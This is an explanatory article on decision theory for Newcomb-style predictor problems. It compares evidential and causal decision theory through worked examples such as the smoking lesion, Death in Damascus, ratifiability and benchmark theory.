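# Decision theory for predictor problems: when to average over possible outcomes in Newcomb-style choices

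## Newcomb's problem and three kinds of average

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and desires should choose. A participant faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The participant may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside. Before the choice, a predictor examined the participant and forecast their decision. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nobody can change the contents afterwards. The participant knows all this and the predictor's accuracy, R, which is the probability that the forecast is correct given either choice.

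| | Predictor forecast one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor forecast two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

When R is high, most people end up in the top-left or bottom-right cell. One-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, which is the simple argument for taking one box. The simple argument for taking both compares the cells within each column. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there.

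In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz sharpens the second argument by imagining a friend who knows what is in the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would pay better. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the participant can work out the advice without seeing the signal, and arguably without having the friend. One-boxers respond by asking two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?" The philosopher David Lewis, in a 1981 paper with that question as its title, answers for the two-boxers that they never had a million to choose.

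The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published the first article on it, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", in 1969. Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced it to a wider public in 1973. Nozick reviewed the readers' letters for a sequel, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), and found that 89 of the first 148 writers favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both. The other 22 proposed cheating or thought the set-up impossible.

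Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way, towards taking two boxes. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% towards one, and 31% gave some other answer. Decision theorists are less divided, though the sample is small. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same survey, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

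In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues that people still disagree about Newcomb's problem after fifty-seven years because the discussion is too abstract. He proposes asking how the predictor works. Neal would take both boxes if the predictor relied on statistics about categories of people, as a predictor could today. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that a participant who might be the simulation should take one box. Few one-boxers will agree with taking both boxes in the statistical case, since they would take one box whether the predictor was merely good or nearly perfect.

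### Acts, states, outcomes and dominance

An example that Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, takes from the statistician Leonard Savage illustrates the terms act, state and outcome. A cook is making an omelette with five good eggs and has a sixth that may be rotten. The two possible acts are breaking the sixth egg into the bowl and leaving it out. A state is a way the world may be that the agent's present act does not cause. Here the two states are that the egg is good and that it is rotten. An outcome is what an act yields in a state, and its description should include everything the agent cares about. Breaking the egg yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. Leaving it out yields a five-egg omelette in both states.

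The cook's credence in a state is a degree of belief, treated as a probability. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the cook wants it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the cook gives the six-egg omelette a utility of 10, the five-egg omelette 8 and the ruined one 0, and has a credence of 0.9 that the egg is good. Breaking the egg then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, while leaving it out has a certain utility of 8. The cook should therefore break the egg, and should leave it out only if the credence is below 0.8.

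One act dominates another if it has a better outcome in every state. Neither of the cook's two acts dominates the other, because breaking the sixth egg is better if that egg is good and worse if it is rotten. But leaving the sixth egg out dominates leaving it out and also throwing away one of the five good eggs, because the omelette then has five eggs instead of four in both states. The cook can reject throwing away a good egg without any view on how likely the sixth is to be rotten. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing in the same way, so a two-boxer doesn't need an opinion on how likely the opaque box is to be full.

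Dominance reasoning can mislead, however. A student reasons that she will either pass an exam or fail it, that in either case she would have more fun not studying, and that she should therefore not study. Schwarz gives passing a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, and failing a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. Not studying has the higher utility whether she passes or fails. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't, so studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Her mistake is to treat "pass" and "fail" as states when they depend on what she does.

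So dominance reasoning needs states that are independent of the acts, and independence can mean two things. States are causally independent of an act if the act has no influence on them. They are probabilistically independent of it if learning that the agent performs the act would not change anyone's credence in them. In the student's case, the states are independent in neither sense. In Newcomb's problem, they are causally but not probabilistically independent, because the participant cannot influence what is in the opaque box, yet the choice is strong evidence about it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by the outcomes one would expect on learning that the agent performs it, and its defenders require probabilistic independence for dominance reasoning. Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what the agent can expect it to cause, and its defenders require only causal independence.

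Nozick argues for the causal reading with a story, restated in Gardner's column, about a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines people to scholarship. The son somewhat prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but becoming a scholar would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball to live longer. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the choice of career cannot change who his father was. Yet Nozick did not think the story settled Newcomb's problem, because whatever makes the story easy and Newcomb's problem hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who relies on the parallel has to explain the difference in clarity some other way.

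Whether one option dominates also depends on how the columns are chosen. Nozick also sorted the four payoffs under "prediction correct" and "prediction incorrect". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither dominates. These headings are probabilistically independent of the act, since R is the same for both options, but they are not causally independent of it. If the million is already in the box, the participant makes the prediction correct by taking one box and incorrect by taking two. "Correct" and "incorrect" are therefore not states under the definition used here, though a one-boxer may well object to that definition.

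Not all two-boxers rely on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells give counterexamples to the causal dominance principle and defend two-boxing on other grounds.

### What counts as a Newcomb problem

A predictor problem is a decision problem whose payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice or policy. Newcomb's problem is the best-known example. Small changes to the story can remove the conflict between the two arguments, so Neal lists thirteen conditions that a valid version must meet.

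Several of them concern the physical set-up. The participants are humans drawn from a population in which some people take one box and some take both. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Its examination does not affect anyone's thinking. After the predictor has filled the boxes, participants have plenty of time to deliberate and are free to change their minds. This order is essential because thoughts that come before the prediction could causally influence it, which might give even a causal decision theorist a reason to think one-boxing thoughts.

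Other conditions concern belief: R is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, and participants have strong evidence for its value. The most demanding condition is that nothing else a participant knows, including how the deliberation is going, should change the participant's credence that the prediction is correct given the act. Neal shows that a story can easily violate this condition. In a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides, so her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents.

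The last two conditions concern what participants want. Their utility is proportional to money, and only the money from a single episode matters. They are not trying to influence a future prediction or what anyone else receives, and they do not care about the predictor's wealth. Neal adds that this probably means nobody may take part twice, a rule that Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* also sets. The puzzle would be much easier without this rule. Someone who expected to meet the predictor again next week would have a good causal reason, unrelated to today's money, to take one box today, because doing so could build a record that causes next week's box to be full.

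Real experiments tend not to meet all the listed requirements. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% of them took one box. As Neal points out, no such program existed, the stakes were around a dollar, and the participants had little time to think. The result is better evidence about how people respond to a description of the problem than about what they would do with a million dollars at stake.

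People who accept most of the conditions still disagree about whether a participant may toss a coin to decide and how accurate the predictor must be. Nozick ruled out coin tosses by having the predictor leave the box empty for anyone expected to randomise. Neal sees no good reason for the ban, but also little reason for a participant to want to toss a coin. On accuracy, Nozick insisted on near-certainty and presumed that everyone would take both boxes at R = 0.6. Neal doubts that, and notes that many philosophers work with R = 0.9. With these payoffs, EDT and CDT conflict at any R above 0.5005, which is barely better than chance.

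### Three things to average

An expected utility is an average weighted by probability. In predictor problems, one might average any of three things, and the disputes are about which average is relevant to a single choice.

The first average is over the states the agent cannot rule out. For example, a cook who does not know whether the sixth egg is good averages the values of a six-egg omelette and a ruined one, weighting each by its probability.

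The second kind of average is taken over many cases, where a case is one instance of an agent facing a given problem. If R is 0.9, then 1,000 one-boxers will win an average of about $900,000 each, and 1,000 two-boxers about $101,000.

The third kind of average covers branches, the ways things can go after a chance event or an observation, including branches that the agent now knows are not real. In the problem called counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks the agent for $100 after a fair coin has landed tails. An agent who pays does so because, if the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given $10,000 to anyone it expected to pay on tails.

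Averaging over states is easily confused with averaging over cases, because the two can give the same figure. A participant who takes R = 0.9 as the credence that the box is full, given one-boxing, also arrives at $900,000. Neal's condition on private knowledge allows the participant to use the frequency among other people as this credence. But a two-boxer, who averages over the same two states, uses the same credence in a full box for both acts, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever that credence is.

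The economist William Bamberger, in a letter to Gardner's column, thought that this slide was the one-boxers' whole mistake. He wrote that they compute the average payoff of the people who choose each way, not the payoffs open to a given individual. Nozick found the distinction useful but incomplete, since it leaves open which probabilities the individual should use. The individual could use probabilities that vary with the act, because the act is evidence about what is in the box, or probabilities that stay fixed, because the act has no influence on the box.

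Buchak says one attraction of maximising expected value is that repeated trials of a gamble average out to it, so someone who follows the rule does better over time. This is of limited help in Newcomb's problem, where the participant has no repeated trials. Under Neal's last condition, the participant cares about one payment, which will be one of the four amounts in the table. Neither of the averages, $900,000 and $101,000, is among them.

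Averaging over branches goes further, because it includes outcomes the agent knows did not happen. The agent who pays after tails, for example, already knows how the coin landed. The same issue arises in a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the participant can see the million. Most defenders of EDT and of CDT would take both boxes there, but Neal notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who accept neither theory, would leave the $1,000. One way to defend their choice is to evaluate a policy, a rule that gives an act for every observation the agent might make. This evaluation counts what the policy would earn in the branch where the million is missing, even though the participant can see it.

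## How evidential and causal decision theory value an act

Evidential and causal decision theory use the same credences and utilities, and both average over the states the agent cannot rule out. They differ only in how much weight they give each state. Let A be an act, K a state, P the agent's credence, and V(A & K) the utility of doing A in state K. Σ means to calculate the product for every K and add the results.

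- EDT: expected utility of A = Σ P(K | A) × V(A & K)
- CDT: expected utility of A = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

P(K | A), "the probability of K given A", is how confident the agent would be of K on learning that she does A. P(K) is her present credence in K, which is the same for every act she compares. When an act gives no evidence about the state, as when the cook decides about the sixth egg, P(K | A) equals P(K) and the two theories assign the act the same value.

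Buchak traces the evidential formula to Richard Jeffrey, who in 1965 proposed treating preferences as preferences between items of news. On this view, an agent should do whatever she would be most glad to learn that she does. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed a causal formula whose weights are the probabilities of statements like "if I were to do A, K would happen". The simpler causal formula above follows Lewis, who returned to Savage's plain credences and put the causal information into the choice of states.

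Lewis's formula works only if the acts have no influence on the states. A causalist (a defender of CDT) therefore cannot use "pass" and "fail" as the states in the exam example, and needs states that describe how the student's result depends on studying. Suppose she is 20% confident that she would pass either way, 70% that she would pass only if she studied, and 10% that she would fail either way. Her chance of passing is then 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't, so the two acts have the same expected utilities as in the earlier calculation. An evidentialist (a defender of EDT) gets those figures directly from the student's credence in passing given each act.

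### Newcomb's problem in numbers

In Newcomb's problem, the two theories weight the outcomes differently. In the table, R = 0.9, utility equals dollars, and q is the participant's credence that the opaque box is full.

| | Weight on "full" | Weight on "empty" | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, one box | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 |
| EDT, both boxes | 0.1 | 0.9 | $101,000 |
| CDT, one box | q | 1 − q | $1,000,000 × q |
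| CDT, both boxes | q | 1 − q | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 |

The second row is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000. In the last two rows, q cancels out, so two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more.

The participant's value for q depends on what she expects to do. If she is sure that she will take both boxes, q is 0.1, and CDT and EDT both give two-boxing an expected utility of $101,000. They disagree about the act she rejects. EDT values one-boxing at $900,000, while CDT values it at $100,000, because the box is probably empty and would still be empty if she left the $1,000 behind.

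The accuracy at which EDT switches to one box follows from setting the first two rows against each other for a general R. One-boxing is better when

1,000,000 × R > 1,001,000 × (1 − R) + 1,000 × R.

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × R, so the condition is 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. The threshold is low because the possible million is much larger than the certain thousand. Neal notes that an R above 0.55 would be enough even if the larger prize were only ten times the smaller.

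Neal wonders whether people who profess EDT would follow it in every case. Suppose the predictor is right about only 20% of one-boxers but 90% of two-boxers. One-boxing is then worth $200,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so EDT favours giving up the $1,000 for a box that is 80% likely to be empty. Some evidentialists would accept this, since one-boxing still doubles the probability of a million, from 10% to 20%, but it is a much less comfortable choice than one-boxing in the usual problem.

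### Conditioning on an act and setting it

Statisticians know this contrast as the difference between a correlation and a causal effect. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) defines both theories using structural equations, a tool from statistics. Each equation gives the value of one variable as a function of its causes and an extra term for whatever the model leaves out.

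In the Newcomb model, a variable G covers the traits the predictor goes by, such as age and education. These traits influence the prediction, Y, and also, partly by way of the agent's beliefs and decision theory, the act, A. Both Y and A take the value 0 for one box and 1 for two. The act has no influence on the prediction, which came earlier. With the usual prizes, the participant's winnings are

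U = 1,000 × A + 1,000,000 × (1 − Y).

Conditioning on A = 0 leaves every equation in place and averages U over the participants who take one box. The same traits influence both the act and the prediction, so the predictor expected most of these participants to take one box, and their average is high. Setting A = 0 replaces the equation for A with the value 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The prediction then stays the same, and changing A from 0 to 1 adds exactly $1,000. In Sjölander's definitions, an EDT agent picks the act with the highest conditional expectation of U, and a CDT agent picks the act with the highest expectation of U when A is set. Each agent uses its own subjective model of the situation.

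The definitions also give a more general threshold. EDT favours one-boxing when the probability of a two-box prediction is higher among two-boxers than among one-boxers by more than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, here 0.001. If the predictor is equally accurate about both groups, that difference is R − (1 − R) = 2R − 1, which exceeds 0.001 when R is above 0.5005, the same threshold as before.

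Sjölander also lets the agent's decision theory influence the prediction, to ask which theory a policy-maker should spread through a population. What one participant should do once the prediction is made is a separate question. The equations don't settle it, but they show what each side has to defend. A causalist asks the participant to treat her choice as if it came from outside the system, although it comes from the traits the predictor studied. An evidentialist treats her choice as a sign of those traits, and so lets it raise or lower the value of an act through a prediction that the act cannot affect.

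### The smoking lesion

Causalists have often argued from medical cases, where most people's intuitions are on their side. Nozick's scholar's gene is one such case, and the smoking lesion is now the standard one. In this story, Susan correctly believes that smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, so smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers. Susan would enjoy smoking, and as far as Neal knows, everyone agrees that she should smoke.

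In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz works through a version of the case with a gene in place of the lesion. Smoking has a utility of 1 without cancer and −9 with it, and abstaining has a utility of 0 without cancer and −10 with it. The agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. Under EDT, the expected utility of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and that of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so she should abstain. CDT uses the same credence in cancer for both acts, so the expected utility of smoking is higher by 1 whatever that credence is.

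Tobacco companies promoted a story of this kind in the 1950s, assuming that people who believed it would keep smoking. But under a simple application of EDT, those people should quit. Schwarz describes the causalist's complaint as a contrast between good news and good outcomes. Abstaining would be good news for Susan, but it would do nothing to keep her healthy, so she would be giving up a pleasure only to avoid a piece of evidence.

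Evidentialists usually answer with the "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. If the lesion makes people smoke, it presumably does so by making them want to. Susan can notice this desire, the tickle, before she decides, and once she has, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. The invented figures below, for 2,000 people, reproduce Schwarz's 80% and 20%.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Cancer rate, smokers and non-smokers alike |
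|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the craving | 900 | 100 | 87.5% |
| Do not feel it | 100 | 900 | 12.5% |

The cancer rate is 80% among all smokers and 20% among all non-smokers, but within each row smokers and non-smokers have the same rate. If Susan feels the craving, her credence in cancer is 0.875 whether or not she smokes. EDT then values smoking at 0.875 × (−9) + 0.125 × 1 = −7.75 and abstaining at −8.75, so smoking is better by 1, as it is under CDT.

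Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, sees this as EDT borrowing from causal decision theory. The lesion is a confounder, a common cause that creates a correlation between two things that do not influence each other. A causalist sees conditioning on the craving as a way of holding the confounder fixed. An evidentialist can reply that Susan needs no causal theory to pick out the craving, because she should condition on everything she knows, including her craving.

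### How far the tickle defence goes

The defence assumes that the lesion affects smoking only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and that she knows those beliefs and desires well enough. When both assumptions hold, EDT and CDT agree, so the case is no longer evidence for or against EDT. Arif Ahmed, a leading evidentialist, accepts that someone who can feel the tickle is not in a situation that tests the two theories. Neal also doubts whether the defence explains anyone's judgement. He suspects that people reason causally when they conclude that Susan should smoke, and that the tickle was added afterwards to remove the causal part.

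Neal also changes the story to make the first assumption false. Suppose everybody wants to smoke, and everybody knows that smoking and cancer are correlated but neither causes the other. Some people smoke and some abstain, but interviewers find no difference in their beliefs or desires. The lesion must then work by inclining people towards a particular decision rule, such as CDT. Susan has no tickle to notice before she decides, so EDT tells her to abstain. Neal thinks she should smoke here too, for the same reason as before.

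Eells and Ahmed both considered such a lesion and dismissed it. Eells assumed that a rational agent's decision rule could not depend on whether she had a lesion. Neal replies that this would require everyone involved to have settled on the correct decision theory, which is hard to believe after decades of argument over Newcomb's problem. Ahmed objected that a realistic lesion would also have to produce smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation. That is a fair point about the ordinary story, but in Neal's version everyone knows about the correlation. This makes the case stranger, so intuitions about it are less reliable. *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, which Eells later wrote with Sober, defends EDT without his earlier assumption that a common cause, once known, removes all correlation between its effects.

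If the tickle defence worked in Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist would take both boxes. It would work, for example, if the predictor went only by people's first inclinations. An evidentialist who noticed her own inclination would then already have all the evidence about the box that her choice could give her, so she would take both boxes for the extra $1,000. Neal's condition on private knowledge excludes such a predictor. Ahmed has explained how the condition could hold in a related problem, where two people with similar minds choose separately. If they share a way of deliberating, neither can tell from her starting inclinations where the deliberation will end, and she finds out only by deciding.

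An evidentialist can therefore approve of Susan's smoking and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. This makes the smoking lesion a weaker objection to evidential decision theory than it first seems, since Newcomb's problem may lack the feature that makes the answer obvious in Susan's case. In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, Horwich argues more generally that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute.

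### A predictor built from ordinary statistics

Ahmed has called Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. Neal thinks someone with enough money and few scruples could set one up today, because the predictor need only be moderately good, and people in different categories, who differ in almost every other habit, probably also differ in how they choose. Neal's example sorts participants into sixteen categories by whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³.

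The predictor first has to find out how often people in each category take one box. Asking them is unreliable, because people often choose differently when real money is at stake. So the predictor recruits a sample, uses fake evidence to convince them that they face a predictor of accuracy R, and watches what they choose. If the results wouldn't support predictions of accuracy R, the predictor tries again with a new sample and a lower R. Once the claimed accuracy matches what the predictor can achieve, it can begin the real sessions and tell later participants about its true record of success.

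The predictor must be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, so predicting the majority choice in each category is not quite enough. Neal gives an example with two categories. In the larger, which contains 80% of the population, 5% of people take one box, while in the smaller 55% do. A predictor that went by the majority would be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, its accuracy is 77% for both groups.

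There is a little evidence that choices are this predictable. The program in Shafir and Tversky's experiment did not exist, but they later found a simple rule, based on participants' earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these rates are probably too high, because they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people.

It is harder to make the participant's own credences fit the problem. If she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. She can still face a Newcomb problem if the categories depend on things she does not know about herself, such as brain volume, or if she has little idea how people like her choose. Neal admits that private knowledge could still prevent this for some participants. But his argument needs only a Newcomb problem that one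 can imagine without magic, and the scheme provides one.

Neal then argues that two-boxing is right in such a case. In his example, a town was settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and family ties. A predictor achieves an accuracy of 0.8, perhaps by using library records or bowling scores. A participant does not know which differences matter. But Neal thinks that if she learned exactly how her choice was connected with the prediction, she would see that she should take both boxes, just as Susan should smoke. Since this holds for every possible connection, she should take both boxes even without knowing which one is real.

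Neal also describes an "impersonal" problem to bring out the causal intuition. In it, the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population, such as all adults in Toronto. The opaque box is full for everybody if most of them would take one box, and empty otherwise. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. A participant who sees herself as typical should treat her own choice as evidence about the majority. If she starts with even credences, taking one box raises her credence that the box is full to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000.

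Yet every two-boxer in Toronto leaves with exactly $1,000 more than every one-boxer, because either they all get the million or none of them do. This illustrates the case for two-boxing vividly, but an evidentialist can reply that it compares people in the same city, where the box's contents are the same for everyone, and the participant does not know which kind of city she lives in. Across many cities, half of each kind, one-boxers would win more on average, because most of them would live where the box is full. So the impersonal problem makes the causalist's comparison easier to see but does not show that it is the right one.

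Ahmed's reply to an earlier argument by the philosopher John Pollock also applies to the argument about the town. Pollock supposed that the predictor relied on a single gene and that the participant could take a test for it. Whatever the result, she would then take both boxes, so Pollock concluded that she should take both without the test. Ahmed answers that these are different problems, because her choice is evidence about what is in the box only before the test. One-boxing can therefore be rational before the test and two-boxing after it. Assuming that this change makes no difference would amount to assuming that EDT is false.

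The exam example partly supports Ahmed. The student should study, even though she would wish she hadn't if she learned that she was going to pass, or if she learned that she was going to fail. So an act can be better whatever the news turns out to be and still be the wrong choice for someone who hasn't heard it. A causalist will say that this happens only because studying affects the result, which returns us to the original disagreement about what kind of independence matters.

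Ahmed's position has the awkward consequence that EDT sometimes recommends turning down free information about the box. Suppose Pollock's test is free, the participant thinks the two variants of the gene equally likely, and agreeing to the test is no evidence about which she has. If she takes the test, she will then take both boxes, with an expected $501,000. If she declines it and takes one box at R = 0.9, she expects $900,000, so EDT recommends declining. (Neal thinks an evidentialist with his version of the lesion would pay to be tested, but the same arithmetic suggests that she would refuse.) Schwarz credits the point to the philosopher Brian Skyrms and has readers show, as an exercise, that a follower of EDT would pay the predictor £500 to keep the contents of the box secret.

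## Options that look worse once chosen

In Newcomb's problem, a causalist can choose without knowing how likely the opaque box is to be full. In some other predictor problems, the best act depends on how likely the agent thinks each prediction is, and those credences change as she makes up her mind.

Gallow gives a simple example in *Riches and Rationality*. An agent must open either a black door or a white door. A predictor that is 80% accurate has left $100 behind whichever door it predicted she would not open.

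Suppose she is about to open the black door. The predictor probably expected this, so her credence that the money is behind the white door is 0.8. The black door is then worth $20 and the white door $80. If she changes her mind, the two values swap, so whichever door she settles on, the other looks better.

More generally, let p be her credence that she will open the black door. Her credence that the money is behind the white door is then 0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6 × p, so CDT values the white door at 20 + 60 × p dollars and the black door at 80 − 60 × p. Fusco (2023) discusses this effect as "decision dependence" in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. The predictor's accuracy given each act stays the same, so when her credence in the acts changes, her credence about where the money is has to change too. EDT avoids this difficulty because it values each door on the supposition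 that she opens it. Both doors are then worth $20 whatever p is, and she may open either.

The classic form of the problem is Death in Damascus, from the 1978 paper in which Gibbard and Harper proposed their causal formula. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death will go to the city written in an appointment book, and a highly reliable prediction of where the man will be determines which city is written there. Deciding to flee gives the man strong evidence that Death will be in Aleppo, so he would do better to stay. But deciding to stay gives him equally strong evidence that Death will be in Damascus.

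In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan used a similar instability to argue that following CDT can lead to bad choices. In his example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he thinks that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose pressing has a utility of 10 if he is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, while not pressing has a utility of 0. Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, but it would be 0.95 if he learned that he was going to press. Before he decides, the expected utility of pressing under CDT is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5, so according to CDT he should press. Once he has decided to press, it falls to 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−90) = −85.

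### Ratifiability and equilibrium

One response is to rule out any option that the agent would want to abandon once she had decided on it. Jeffrey called an option ratifiable if no alternative has a higher expected utility, given the credences the agent would have after deciding on that option. Pressing the button is not ratifiable, because once Paul had decided to press, he would prefer not to.

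In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) uses a general table that helps compare this response with others. The letters in the table stand for utilities, and the predictor is almost perfect.

| | Predictor expected Up | Predictor expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Up | a | b |
| Choose Down | c | d |

Up is ratifiable if a is at least as large as c, and Down is ratifiable if d is at least as large as b. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. In a door game with an almost perfect predictor, a and d are $0 while b and c are $100, so neither door is ratifiable. The philosopher William Harper accepted that such problems have no rational choice. That is hard to believe of the door game, because the agent has to open one of the doors and could win $100 with either.

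Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce instead treat the agent's wavering as part of good reasoning. She starts with some credence about what she will do, calculates the causal expected utilities, becomes more inclined towards the better option and recalculates. If p starts at 0.7, the white door is worth $62 and the black door $38, so p falls. If it falls as far as 0.4, the black door is worth $56 and the white door $44, so p rises again. With small enough adjustments she settles at 0.5, where both doors are worth $50, so she can stop deliberating and pick either one.

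The same process stops Paul from rushing to press the button. As he becomes more inclined to press, he becomes more confident that he is a psychopath, and when that credence reaches 0.1, the two options are equally good. A tie is a better result than a recommendation to press, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks he clearly shouldn't press.

The $50 in the door game is also suspicious, because it assumes that the agent's final choice of door is unrelated to where the money is. The predictor is 80% accurate about that choice, so, as Gallow points out, she should still expect only $20. A defender of the equilibrium could suppose that the predictor foresees her indecision but not which door she finally picks. That would be a different game, in which she could raise her expected winnings to $50 by being unpredictable. Tossing a coin whose result the predictor could not foresee would have the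 same effect, and Gallow's rules forbid coins and dice.

### Comparing options within a state

Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory (2013) does not require the agent to look for a stable credence. It starts from what Wedgwood calls Gandalf's principle. According to Bassett's *A critique of benchmark theory* (2015), this principle requires us to judge an act in a given state only against other acts in that state. An act should get no credit for being likely to occur in a state where every act has a good outcome.

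Schwarz sets out the theory in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*. It takes its probabilities from EDT and its states from CDT, and replaces the utility of each outcome with the difference between that utility and the average for the state:

benchmark value of A = Σ P(K | A) × (V(A & K) − average utility of the options in K).

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing always pays $500 more than the average for its column and one-boxing always pays $500 less, so taking both boxes is the better choice under the theory.

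Gallow and David Barnett have a similar rule for problems with two options. For each option, the agent uses the credences she would have after choosing it to calculate how much better she would expect the other option to be. This is the option's expected loss, and she takes the option whose expected loss is smaller. The rule always agrees with benchmark theory. In the door game, each door has an expected loss of $60, so she may open either. For Paul, pressing the button has an expected loss of 85. If his credence that he is a psychopath would still be about 0.05 after he decided not to press, not pressing has an expected loss of only about 5, so he should not press.

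The rule is less attractive in another of Gallow's examples, in which the agent takes one of two envelopes. Envelope Y contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected her to take Y, and nothing if it expected her to take X. The predictor is 90% accurate.

| | Expected value of X | Expected value of Y | Expected loss from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After deciding on X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
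| After deciding on Y | $90 | $20 | $70 |

Neither envelope is ratifiable. Deliberation settles when the agent is 7/8 confident of taking X, since X then has a 20% chance of containing the $100 and an expected value of $20, the same as Y. EDT recommends Y, because a certain $20 is better than an expected $10. The rule of least loss recommends X, so an agent who follows it gives up a certain $20 for a 10% chance of $100, only because taking the $20 would have made her think she was missing an expected $90. Gallow defends this by comparing how much wealth each choice would create over a long run, but it is hard to accept as advice about two envelopes.

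### A family of causal theories

In the door game, each option looks worse once the agent has chosen it. In Weatherson's general table, each option instead looks better once chosen if a is greater than c and d is greater than b. Both are then ratifiable, so the agent needs some other way to decide. Weatherson gives an example with a = 34, b = 40, c = 22 and d = 44, and finds four different answers among causalists.

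Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson would compare a with d, as EDT does. Wedgwood, Gallow, Barnett and Abelard Podgorski would compare a + b with c + d. This comparison shows which choice beats its alternative by more, because a + b is greater than c + d exactly when a − c is greater than d − b. Jack Spencer and Fusco would permit either option, while Joyce's answer depends on what the agent expects to do when she starts deliberating.

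| Version of CDT | Verdict in the example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arntzenius, Gustafsson | Down | 44 is greater than 34 |
| Wedgwood, Gallow, Podgorski, Barnett | Up | 34 + 40 is greater than 22 + 44 |
| Spencer, Fusco | Either | Each option is better once chosen |
| Joyce | Depends on the starting credence | Up is ahead if the credence in Up is above 0.25 |

The threshold in the last row comes from the causal formula. If p is the agent's credence that she will choose Up, Up is worth 34 × p + 40 × (1 − p) and Down is worth 22 × p + 44 × (1 − p). The difference is 16 × p − 4, so Up is better when p is above 0.25. An agent who starts above this figure will become more confident of choosing Up, and one who starts below it will move towards Down. So two people with the same desires and the same evidence about the predictor could rationally make different choices because they began with different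 expectations about what they would choose.

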